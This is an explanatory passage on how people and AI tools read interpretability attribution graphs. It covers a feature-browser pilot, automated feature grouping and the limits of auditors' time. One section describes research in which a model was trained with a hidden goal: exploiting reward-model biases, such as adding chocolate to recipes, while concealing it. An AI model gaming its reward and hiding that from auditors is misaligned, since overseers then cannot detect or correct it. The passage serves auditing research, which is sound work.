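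Ameisen and colleagues call managing cognitive load one of the fundamental challenges of interpretability and say their attribution graphs still take considerable time and effort to understand, but they did not measure that load. Some readers probably stop once they have an account that makes sense, without looking for other routes through the graph. This is an inference from experiments on other tools, such as the one by Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists quickly accepted charts that agreed with common sense.

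### Five students with a feature browser

Kerrigan and colleagues tested their browser with five PhD students who studied interpretability and already knew the method. Each joined a two-hour video call, took a tutorial and answered practice questions. The students then had 30 minutes to explore the news model and look for features linked to its predictions and mistakes.

At one feature a minute, a student would have seen about 0.5% of the 6,144 features, so what she learned would depend heavily on which features the software ranked first. She could choose the ranking, for example by asking for features that are active when the model misclassifies science articles as business ones.

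The students rated the browser's usability at 70 to 90 out of 100, with an average of 79. They commonly asked to see whole articles instead of snippets. Some had found features linked to many errors but couldn't tell whether the model was wrong or the articles had the wrong topic labels. They wanted more evidence instead of settling for either explanation.

That is weak evidence against satisficing, and it comes from people who were unusually interested in the subject and knew the researchers were recording them. Everyone had the same 30 minutes, and Kerrigan and colleagues measured neither workload nor the accuracy of the students' conclusions. The pilot therefore can't show whether time pressure or cognitive load led to mistakes.

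### Looking for a hidden goal

An auditor may have to find something that a model has learned to conceal. Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal. It learned to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong.

Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases inside this model. It was active in all 100 short texts they formatted as conversations with an assistant, but in only one of the same texts without that formatting. They already knew about the hidden goal, so their result doesn't show how long an auditor would need to discover it.

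One of their examples shows how easily an auditor could misjudge the influence of such a goal even after finding it. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The features for the biases appeared in the graph, and when the researchers suppressed them, the answer changed to "vegetables". Other features, such as those for herbs, had pushed the answer towards chocolate more strongly, but an auditor might still conclude from this test that the hidden goal was the main cause. Lindsey and colleagues think training had given the model a separate habit of mentioning chocolate whenever it discussed recipes. To discover such a habit, an auditor has to compare the strength of all the routes to the answer, even after a test seems to have confirmed the first one.

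Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous mechanism, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe. An auditor who stops searching because a report is due has even less basis for saying the model has no hidden goal.

### Can an AI do the reading?

Anthropic suggested in 2025 that AI might help people make sense of longer prompts. Patel and colleagues tested a simple version, in which a language model does the labelling and grouping:

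1. It describes each feature from five example texts and from the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely.
2. It sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups.
3. It assigns the remaining features to groups in batches of 50.
4. It drops irrelevant groups, merges duplicates and moves misplaced features.

They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups of about the same size as the human ones, and 67% of the time for the human groups. When it had to recognise texts that activated a group, it scored 82% for both kinds. A language model also wrote the descriptions for both kinds of group, so the scores show that one AI can recognise what another has described. They don't show that people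 would understand the original model better.

In another test, the software analyzed graphs for 100 questions like the one about Dallas and found the middle step in 97. Suppressing the features it identified made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. But these questions have a known middle step. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show how the model worked.

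*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI's descriptions of eight groups of features with an expert's. Another AI predicted each group's behaviour from its description, and the score was the correlation between the predictions and the real behaviour. The AI's and the expert's descriptions of what activated a group scored about the same (0.77 and 0.78), but the AI's descriptions of the group's effect on the output scored higher (0.81 against 0.65). The AI had an advantage, because the researchers kept the best-scoring of its 20 descriptions each time.

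Arora and colleagues also used their software to investigate a prompt that sometimes made a model give dangerous medical advice. The user in the prompt mentions five leftover pills and says, "I really need to rush." When the researchers switched off a group labelled "urgent medication reminders", the model stopped giving harmful answers. Someone who read only the label might conclude that the model had given bad advice because the user was in a hurry. But the researchers think this group helps the model follow instructions in general, so that explanation is probably wrong, even though the label fits the prompt and switching the group off has a large effect.

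### Checking the summary

Patel and colleagues' software and *ADAG* both follow fixed steps, so these results don't show how well an AI agent would do if it chose which features to examine and which tests to run. Either way, the reader still has to decide whether to believe the summary. Experiments on AI advice suggest that people will check a summary least when it matches what they expected, but neither Patel and colleagues nor *ADAG* tested this.

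An AI can also determine which results people see. Patel and colleagues had one AI annotate 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia and another choose ten for people to review. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, features about rivers were active even though the sentence hadn't mentioned water, apparently because the model was preparing to name a river.

At an hour and a half per graph, annotating all 1,000 by hand would take 1,500 hours, and annotating ten would take 15. The automatic labelling costs about 5 cents for a graph of this size, or $50 for the whole set. However, the two discoveries don't show how many interesting graphs the AI rejected.

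To find out, someone could read a random sample of the other 990. Twenty graphs would take about 30 hours. If none of the 20 were interesting, the true share could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval), which would mean nearly 140 missed graphs. People's limited time would still restrict how thoroughly they could check the AI's selection.

Individual summaries may be easier to check if they include a prediction. For example, a summary in which the model went through Texas could include the prediction that swapping Texas for California will change the answer to Sacramento. A reader can test that without studying the whole graph, much as a person can check a maze by tracing the path. But a summary that wrongly attributed the chocolate in the soup to the hidden goal would pass the same kind of test. To catch that mistake, the reader would also have to go back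 to the graph and see how strongly each of the other routes pushed towards chocolate.
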